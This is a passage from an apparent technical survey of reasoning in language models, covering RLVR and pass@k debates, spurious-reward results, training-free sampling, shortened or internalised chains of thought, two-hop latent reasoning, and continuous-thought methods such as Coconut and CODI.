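where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Tokens from better-than-average chains become more probable and the others less probable. The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so there is no benefit in pushing a token's probability further than that in one update.

Every token in a chain shares the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistakes in a chain that reaches the right answer. If all eight chains are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR can therefore make direct progress only on problems that the model already sometimes solves, which is why many researchers doubt that it teaches anything new.

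### Accuracy and coverage

To test this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since nobody knows p, researchers draw n samples, count the c that are right, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 samples of which 2 are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

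Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves the first with probability 20% and the second with probability 4%. After training, the model solves the first with probability 80% and never solves the second.

| Samples per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
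| 1 | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 37% | 50% |
| 8 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who wants a single answer, but the base model can reach more of the problems.

### Whether training adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at larger k. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

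With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains for the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one chain was sound. The same crossover appeared on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's chains, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without giving it new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on chains from a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k they tested.

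A team at NVIDIA disputed this conclusion with ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The team argued that the crossover appears only in fields where the base model is already well trained, and that in other fields longer training expands what a model can do. Fang Wu, Xuan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, then tested its models with up to 16,384 samples per question in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). Out of about 3,400 questions, one ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve.

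The puzzle results support both sides. On a hard graph-colouring task, an early ProRL model was right 96% of the time on one attempt and its base model was right 12% of the time, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. On a leg-counting task, it led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024.

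Some of these limits may come from how developers run the training. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the ProRL team, reports that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 samples per problem, and that raising the number to 512 restarted progress. This is plausible because a larger group of samples is more likely to include a correct solution to a hard problem. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 8% with 16 samples to 92% with 512.

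Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. As Fang Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build new composite abilities by improving sub-tasks that the model can already solve. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 12% of the time. A test with 256 samples would almost certainly show a new ability, even though training had only made familiar steps more reliable.

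Easier problems leave less room for such effects. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. When sampled up to 64 times per problem, the base model solved all of them too. A 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, suggests that training mostly selects among existing solutions on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. This account fits the results better than either extreme. However, all of the evidence comes from fairly small open models, and the developers of the leading models have published no comparable tests.

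### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, training with a poor reward might produce much of the same gain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little to do with correctness. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, started at 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers, and 21.4 points with random rewards.

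Before training, this model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, which it could not run. Solutions with code were right 61% of the time, and those without code 28%. Training with wrong-answer or random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more. With correct rewards, the share also rose at first but later fell below its starting level as the model's solutions in words became more accurate. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

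Random rewards favour no chain on average, so something else must determine how training changes the model. Shao and colleagues trace the change to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Clipping therefore restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, and the model shifts towards what it already tends to produce. When they removed the clipping, random rewards no longer produced a consistent gain.

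The effect depended heavily on the model family. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from spurious rewards or got worse, and the Python sentence cut one Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Mingqi Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the problems this way on a benchmark published after the model's release. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

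Contamination may not explain all of these gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random rewards on OLMo-2 depended on the prompt and on which stage of pretraining the model came from. A review of this work, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), considers the cause still open. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". A higher score after RLVR, especially on an old benchmark, is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason better. Even so, much of Qwen's gain came from writing a different kind of chain. On average, 58% of the gain was on questions where the model switched from words to code.

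### Better sampling without training

If the base model can already produce good chains, a better way of sampling might find them. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) sharpens the distribution over whole chains by raising each chain's probability to the power α = 4 and rescaling, which makes probable chains much more probable. Low-temperature sampling, the usual method, sharpens each token's probability separately. Suppose opening A leads to one solution with probability 40%, and opening B leads to two different solutions with probability 30% each. Sharpening only the opening gives B a probability of 0.6⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or 84%. Sharpening whole chains gives A a probability of 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴), or 61%.

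There are too many possible chains to list, so the method approximates this distribution, without using the correct answer at any step. It repeatedly picks a random point in the current draft, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the old and new versions are.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with the new method and 78.5% after GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone therefore produced two-thirds of the gain that training did. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the new method beat the model trained on mathematics, 57.3% to 53.7%. The new method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, although *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

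The result did not hold on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried the method on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With Qwen3-4B-Base it brought no gain over always choosing the most probable token. On MATH-500 it recovered only 18% of the gain from training, probably in part because their baseline already used a low temperature. Karan and Du's trained model wrote chains averaging only 671 tokens, up from 600 before training, so their experiment gives little evidence about models that have learned to write much longer chains.

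Repeated sampling also requires a way to pick out the right answer. Across the 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues' base model was right 10% of the time on a single attempt and solved 30% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but its most common answer was right for only about 17%. Without a way to check answers, sampling did not replace training here, because the trained model scored 19.3% with one attempt and used about an eighth of the tokens.

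### A few decisions that change the chain

Zhang and colleagues then tested which of the trained model's token choices mattered. They generated each solution with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

All these solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Making the base model start with "Alright", with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. Words such as "Wait" were harder to imitate. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10% to 4.5%, so it matters where the model stops to check. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

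The base model's weights never changed, and the trained model contributed only tokens in the text. This is good evidence that, for this model, training improved the answers mainly by changing what the model wrote. The solutions also grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly the trained model's length, so the result doesn't show whether the better decisions or the extra length mattered more.

### Skipping the thinking

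Another approach is to keep a reasoning model's weights but remove most of its chain. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains. The model normally writes a long exploratory text and then a tidy solution. They filled in the exploratory part with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the model went straight to the solution. This "NoThinking" method still produces written steps, so it tests the value of long exploration, not of chain of thought in general.

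NoThinking did as well as full thinking on two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, using less than a third of the tokens. On most other tasks, it did worse with one attempt but caught up with more attempts. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size did much worse than both on theorem proving, AIME problems and programming, so the training helped even when the model skipped the thinking.

When both methods had the same token budget, NoThinking often won. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, it scored 51.3%, against 28.9% for full thinking. But the researchers enforced the budget by interrupting the model and forcing an answer, which penalises a model that has only started to explore. With about 3,500 tokens, full thinking was better on a single attempt, though NoThinking led again with two or more. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the same reversal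 on MMMU, an exam with images. Thinking scored 61.6% with a limit of 1,024 tokens, below the 68.9% without thinking, but reached 76.0% with 16,000. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) also found that thinking does worse under tight limits. Short chains therefore have an advantage when budgets are equal and small, and many short attempts are a good use of tokens when a program can check the results.

### What these designs can assign to the chain

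An experiment that keeps a model's weights fixed can measure how much writing out steps adds to its score. Greenblatt found a gain of 45 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems. Comparisons of base and trained models can't measure this gain, because both models write steps. NoThinking can't measure it either, because it removes only the exploration.

Even a complete experiment would not divide the gain neatly between writing a chain and training. Suppose a base model scores 10% without a chain and 30% with one, and after training it scores 15% and 70%. Of the total gain of 60 points, 20 come from writing alone, 5 come from training alone, and 35 appear only when the model has both. So writing adds 55 points to the trained model, but 35 of them depend on the training. Zhang and colleagues' replacement experiment suggests that this joint part is large for mathematics, since nearly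 all of the benefit of training could pass through the text. The 45 points for Opus 4.5 therefore include whatever its training taught it about writing a useful chain, and no published comparison of its weights before and after that training shows how much this was.

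## Training models to shorten, skip or absorb the steps

Much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning affects its answers through the text it writes, and each token of that text requires a forward pass. Developers can reduce this computation without changing the architecture by training the model to write fewer steps or to do the same work inside its existing layers. The circuit results show that the second option is limited, because the work has to fit into the depth of a single pass.

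### Copying a teacher's hidden states

A model learns from written steps how to solve a problem during training, and uses them to hold intermediate results while answering. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) kept the steps for training but moved the intermediate results into the model's hidden states.

They first trained a teacher model to write full chains. A teacher with L layers that writes T tokens produces a grid of L × T hidden states, which is too many to copy. The researchers kept one per layer, running diagonally from the lowest layer at the start of the chain to the highest layer near its end. The state for layer l comes from token

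t_l = min( ⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T )

where Δ sets the spacing. With 12 layers, a chain of 47 tokens and Δ = 46/11, this picks tokens 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 47.

A student model then learned to answer with these vectors inserted into its own layers, just after the question. Since no teacher is available at test time, a third model, the emulator, learned to predict each layer's vector from the question alone. Finally, the researchers joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on final answers.

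The emulator had trouble with problems that have several valid solutions. If one book collection has 30 volumes and another has 25, a chain can begin with 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator that minimises its average error predicts a blend of the two chains' hidden states, which matches neither. Letting it predict a separate vector for each possible token raised validation accuracy on GSM8K from 11.2% to 20.2%.

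On five-digit multiplication, the method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, from 2% to 96%. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, reached 97% on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones, as would be expected if the work has to fit into the available layers. On GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium scored 22%, compared with 17% after direct training and 44% with a written chain.

The final stage of training also changed the system's method. Before this stage, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but afterwards they could not. Holding the emulator fixed during this stage lowered GSM8K accuracy from 21.9% to 13.0%.

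### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this machinery with a much simpler procedure called stepwise internalisation. One model learns to write the full chain, and training then removes tokens from the beginning of the chain until none are left. If x is the question, y the answer and z₁ to z_m the chain, then after s tokens have gone, training minimises

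−log P( z_{s+1}, …, z_m, y | x )

For example, 12 × 34 equals 12 × 4 + 12 × 30, or 48 + 360. The model reads and writes numbers with the units digit first, so the question appears as 2 1 × 4 3 and the answer, 408, as 8 0 4.

| Stage | What the model must write |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 = 8 0 4 |
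| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

From stage 2 onwards, the model has to work out 48 without writing any of it, but it can still write 360 and then the total. Each stage moves only one more token's worth of work into the hidden states. For longer multiplications, the researchers removed eight tokens per pass through the training data.

Each removal changes the training target abruptly, which made training unstable. The researchers therefore reset the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) after each removal. They also removed a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases, so that the model saw the next stage early. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell when they dropped either precaution, removed 16 tokens at a time, or removed tokens from the end of the chain.

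This table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 Small.

| Task | Direct training | Copied hidden states | Stepwise internalisation | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication | 29 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 5-digit multiplication | 1 | 10 | 95 | 100 |
| 7-digit multiplication | 0 | not tested | 95 | 100 |
| 9-digit multiplication | 0 | not tested | 99 | 100 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 20 | 30 | 41 |

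The written chain for nine-digit numbers has 246 tokens, and the model that had absorbed it answered 11 times as fast as one that wrote it out. GPT-2 Small could not absorb the whole chain for 11-digit numbers, but with a partly shortened chain it was still more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as with the full chain.

The steps of word problems were harder to absorb. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, scored 38% after direct training, 51% after internalisation and 68% with a chain, so it kept less than half of the chain's benefit. Microsoft's Phi-3 kept almost none, scoring 28%, 31% and 74%. At the time, 51% was the highest score for a model that wrote no steps, above GPT-4's 44%. GPT-6 Astra has since far surpassed it on similar problems. Coconut, the continuous-thought model that Shibo Hao helped to build, still uses the training schedule.

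### Why direct training gets stuck

Multiplication is in TC0, so a shallow network can do it in principle. Stepwise internalisation therefore stayed within the limit on depth and produced a solution that direct training had missed.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined how a model learns to absorb intermediate steps. They trained a model with two layers and four attention heads from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. Trained directly, it got less than 1% of products completely right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The two-layer model got every product right when the intermediate steps were included at first and gradually deleted during training.

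Count digit positions from the units, starting at zero, and write aᵢ and bⱼ for the digits of the two numbers. To find digit k of the product, the model needs

ĉ_k = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + (the carry from position k − 1)

Dividing ĉ_k by 10 gives the digit as the remainder and the carry as the whole-number quotient. For the tens digit of 12 × 34, ĉ₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, ĉ₃ is the sum of four digit products and a carry that depends on six more.

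The directly trained model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. In the successful model, the first layer attended to pairs of digits and stored information about their products at different positions in the text, and the second layer collected the products needed for each answer digit.

To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues returned to direct training and added one target, the value of ĉ_k at each answer digit. The model reached 99% without ever seeing a written chain. In this task, the steps mattered because the model learned from them during training which intermediate quantities to compute. Learning this was not enough for the rearrangement puzzles, where models also had to read their intermediate results back in, but those puzzles probably lie outside TC0.

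A reply, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), attributes the difficulty to writing the problem on a single line, which puts digits that interact in long multiplication far apart. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step uses only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The two accounts are compatible, because the grid supplies the arrangement of products that Bai and colleagues' model had to learn.

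### Facts that do not combine

Practicing multiplication on some numbers helps a model with others because the same rule applies to all of them, but a model has to store each fact separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, also point out that a model can do parts of an arithmetic problem in parallel but has to take the steps of a two-hop question in order.

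Researchers taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts in a pair never appeared in the same training document. For 450 pairs, training also included a question that combined the facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered both with and without reasoning steps. The test used 243 other pairs, for which the models had learned only the separate facts.

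The models did well on the new combined questions when they could write the middle step, but performed at chance when they couldn't. Without the written step, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct city no higher probability than a random city from the test.

One possible reason is that the facts are stored in the wrong order. If the first fact is in layer 20 and the second is in layer 10, the model identifies the spouse too late to look up the birthplace. But random placement would put the facts in a usable order about half the time, and accuracy was far below 50%. Forcing the first facts into lower layers and the second into higher ones did not help, and neither did training the model to represent the spouse at a middle layer.

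Accuracy rose above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also rose, to about 20%, when the second fact was a real one learned in pretraining, such as who created the programming language Scala. The models could recall these real facts about 65% of the time when asked directly, so they still had major difficulty combining the two facts.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns to represent "Hay" in one form when it is the answer and needs another form to look up facts about Hay. Writing the name solves this mismatch because the name re-enters the model as an ordinary input. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in an eight-layer model trained on 40,000 artificial facts. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact belonged to the set used in two-hop training,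 even when the first did not, but it failed if the second fact had only ever appeared alone.

The proposed explanation is that the lower layers look up a single fact and the upper layers only turn the result into a word, so the upper layers get no practice at using that result for another lookup. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as hidden states instead of words, substantially improved results on the questions the model had failed, as did running one set of layers twice.

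More data helps only where it covers the right facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. The models got 97% of single facts right but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop statements to pretraining raised accuracy on unseen questions to as much as 76% for people who appeared in such statements, but it stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else. The statements that helped left out the intermediate person, as the test questions did, while statements that named that person had no effect on their own.

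*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers needed grows linearly.

Models can struggle to combine facts even when those facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. He then told them three people's birth years and that Bob was born in the same year as one of them. The 8-billion-parameter transformers gave Bob's birth year correctly about half the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years.

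These failures are not a permanent limit. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions about real facts without writing steps. Large models may manage this because real facts, unlike the invented ones, appear in many contexts and often together. Karmim and colleagues leave that question open.

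### Replacing a long chain with 256 vectors

The chains in the multiplication experiments had at most a few hundred tokens, while reasoning models write thousands. In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested how much of such a chain a model needs to read. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 92.8% of MATH-500 problems with chains averaging 3,529 tokens. When the researchers randomly deleted half of each finished chain, the model still solved 90.6%.

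They conclude that a full chain is not essential. But the model had already written the whole chain before the deletion, and a chain often states its result more than once. If a one-token answer appears three times, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one copy survives. The test shows that a model can read its answer from a damaged chain, which is much easier than finding the answer without writing a chain.

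Latent reasoning tuning adds a separate network of 0.6 billion parameters to a reasoning model. This network takes the reasoning model's hidden states for the question and produces 256 vectors in a single pass. The reasoning model, whose weights do not change, receives these vectors in place of a written chain of thought and generates a solution. The network learns first from correct solutions and then by reinforcement learning on final answers.

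Jiang and colleagues compared this with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a long chain. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | Token limit | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 1,024 | 56.4 |
| 256 vectors | 1,024 | 59.6 |
| Thinking | 1,024 | 56.0 |
| Thinking | 2,048 | 62.6 |
| Thinking | 4,096 | 69.6 |

The vectors outscore the thinking mode only under a limit that cuts many chains short. Their lead over the no-thinking mode comes from GSM8K, where they scored 91.0% against its 73.9%. Their average on the other four benchmarks was slightly lower than the no-thinking mode's. Extra training may also explain part of the lead. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the vectors averaged 41.3% before reinforcement learning and 48.4% after it, while the no-thinking mode, which received no such training, averaged 46.9%.

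The method is fast, however. The smaller model took 11.8 seconds per MATH-500 problem with the vectors, 14.6 without thinking and 71.1 with it.

### Shorter written chains

A less drastic option keeps the steps but uses fewer words. *Chain of Draft* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to use at most five words per step and shows it a few examples in that style. For a problem that asks how many of 20 lollipops someone gave away if 12 are left, the reasoning becomes "20 − x = 12; x = 8". On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 95.4% with ordinary chains of about 205 tokens and 91.1% with drafts of about 44. It scored 53.3% with no steps, so the drafts kept about nine-tenths of the accuracy gain with about a fifth of the tokens.

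Reinforcement learning can also train a model to write shorter chains. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) samples several chains for each problem and uses the length of the shortest correct one as the target. The reward increases for a correct answer and decreases as the chain's length moves further from the target. Yi and colleagues reported that this made outputs 50% to 80% shorter while maintaining accuracy.

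Jiang and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy when they compared ShorterBetter with their own method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the original model averaged 47.7% over the five benchmarks and the ShorterBetter version 39.9%. On GSM8K, the ShorterBetter version scored 60.8% with limits of both 512 and 1,024 tokens, which suggests that it nearly always finished within 512. The original model scored 79.1% with the larger limit. LC-R1, another method that rewards brevity, averaged 48.5%, slightly better than the original. So a length reward need not reduce accuracy, but a target length taken from a few short chains that happened to be correct may teach a small model to stop too soon.

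### Thinking during pretraining

Other researchers want models to practise reasoning much earlier in training. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples in pretraining, arguing that later training tends to sharpen existing skills rather than add missing ones. Another proposal is to have the model write thoughts while it learns to predict ordinary text, and to reward the thoughts that improve its predictions.

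*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B to generate a short thought after every token of a text. A thought earned a higher reward if it made the following words more probable than other thoughts sampled at the same place did. Without training on the test tasks, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% accuracy on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. However, generating a thought at every token takes a lot of compute, and both GSM8K scores were low even for 2024.

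*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong et al., 2025) turns next-token prediction into a task for RLVR. The model reasons about what comes next and earns a reward only if its prediction matches the actual text, so any text can supply problems with checkable answers. The trained 14-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens in a set of mathematics texts, compared with 20.4% for the starting model when it predicted them directly. This is a small gain given that the trained model has to generate a chain of thought for each token. The starting model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's chains, so the experiment did not test pretraining from scratch.

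NVIDIA's *RLP* (Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded reward:

reward = log P(next token | text, thought) − log P̄(next token | text)

P̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without generating a thought first. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 20% to 40%, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. The reward is zero if the thought leaves the probability unchanged and negative if it lowers it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and science by 19%, and that of a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model from 42.8% to 61.3%.

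All three methods reward thoughts that the model writes as tokens, so they make written reasoning more useful, but the model still has to generate it. Karmim and colleagues mention RLP as a possible remedy for the two-hop failures but did not test it.

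## Feeding hidden states back as input

A model that has learned to do its reasoning steps internally still has to fit them into one forward pass. It can get more passes by sending a hidden state back to the first layer instead of a token. A written chain of thought also provides more passes, but it reduces each result to one token from the vocabulary.

### Coconut

The best-known model of this kind is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Let h_t be the final hidden state at position t, W the matrix that converts it into a score for every token, and e(x) the embedding of token x. In an ordinary step, the model samples a token and takes its embedding as the next input:

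x_{t+1} ~ softmax(W h_t), next input = e(x_{t+1})

In a latent step, it skips the sampling:

next input = h_t

The vector h_t is the continuous thought. A special marker after the question starts latent mode, and another ends it and returns the model to writing text. The model doesn't choose tokens in latent mode, so it needs another rule for when to stop. Hao and colleagues tried using a fixed number of thoughts and using a small classifier to decide when to stop. The two methods worked about equally well, so the team used the fixed number.

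A standard model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Coconut trains it to do so by adapting stepwise internalisation, replacing written steps with continuous thoughts one stage at a time. Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls, sells 9 and divides the rest among 3 baskets. If two continuous thoughts replace each written step, training on this problem goes as follows.

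| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15, 15 ÷ 3 = 5, answer 5 |
| 1 | two thoughts, 24 − 9 = 15, 15 ÷ 3 = 5, answer 5 |
| 2 | four thoughts, 15 ÷ 3 = 5, answer 5 |
| 3 | six thoughts, answer 5 |

The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to resemble the step it replaces, as long as it helps the model predict what comes next. In stage 1, the text continues with 24, so the thoughts have to help the model predict that number.

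The drawback is slower training. Ordinary training processes every position of a known text in parallel, but each thought depends on the one before it, so a training example with n thoughts needs n + 1 passes in sequence.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, such as deciding whether every yumpus is a rempus. They built one set, ProsQA, to have many misleading branches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

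| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with pause tokens in place of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

On GSM8K, Coconut was about 9 points less accurate than written chain of thought, though it generated 8 tokens instead of 25. On ProsQA it was almost 20 points more accurate and used 14 tokens instead of 49. Hao and colleagues say it did better on ProsQA because a continuous thought can keep several possible paths open.

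The results with pause tokens cast doubt on that explanation. Like dots, pause tokens carry no result back to the first layer, yet the model that used them scored 96.6% on ProsQA. The training schedule therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain on that task. GSM8K provides better evidence for continuous thoughts, which scored 10 points higher there than pause tokens, although written steps scored even higher.

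The last row shows that Coconut also depends on written chains. Without them to guide training, its thoughts were no better than answering directly.

### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suggest that Coconut falls behind on GSM8K because mistakes at one stage of training carry over into the next. Their method trains the model in a single stage. The same model plays two roles, a teacher that writes out the chain and a student that generates six continuous thoughts before answering. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

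L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

The first two measure how well each role predicts its text. The third compares hidden states at one position, the colon in "The answer is:", where the model is about to give its result:

L_KD = (1/M) Σ_ℓ | h_teacher(ℓ) − h_student(ℓ) |

Here M is the number of layers. This loss changes only the student's states, moving them towards the states the teacher reached by reading a full chain. Shen and colleagues leave the last step out of the teacher's chain because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from that step, and its hidden states would contain little about the reasoning.

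On GSM8K, GPT-2 scored 43.7% with CODI, 44.1% with a written chain and 19.1% with a direct answer. CODI was 2.7 times as fast as the written chain. When the training chains contained full sentences instead of bare equations, CODI was 5.9 times as fast and slightly more accurate, scoring 35.3% compared with 34.8% for the written chain.

The larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, scored 55.6% with CODI and 61.6% with a written chain. On three other sets of word problems, CODI slightly beat written chains with GPT-2 but trailed them by 3 to 6 points with Llama. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that CODI catches up with written chains as models grow.

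### Several paths in one vector

Besides saving tokens, a continuous thought can represent many branches of a search at once in a single vector, as Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning by Superposition*.

Suppose a network has the one-way links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and H→G. The question is whether F or G can be reached from A. Give each node an embedding u of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The continuous thoughts in the proof are then

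| Step | Continuous thought |
|---|---|
| 0 | u_A |
| 1 | (u_A + u_B + u_C) / √3 |
| 2 | (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E) / √5 |
| 3 | (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E + u_F) / √6 |

The nth thought is an equal mixture of every node within n links of A. To answer, the model takes the inner product of the last thought with each candidate's vector. The result is 1/√6, or about 0.41, for u_F and zero for u_G, so the answer is F.

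Two layers are enough for one step. The first copies the start and end of each link into one position. In the second, the current thought attends to every link whose start it already contains and adds the ends of those links. The feedforward module then removes weak traces of other nodes and makes the weights of the remaining nodes equal again.

A model that samples a word after step 0 has to output either B or C. If it outputs B, it reaches the dead end D and must go back. It could instead output both nodes and search the branches together, but that takes a token for every node. Continuous thoughts need only as many steps as the network's diameter, which is the largest number of links on a shortest path between two nodes. For written chains, the best construction known with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes.

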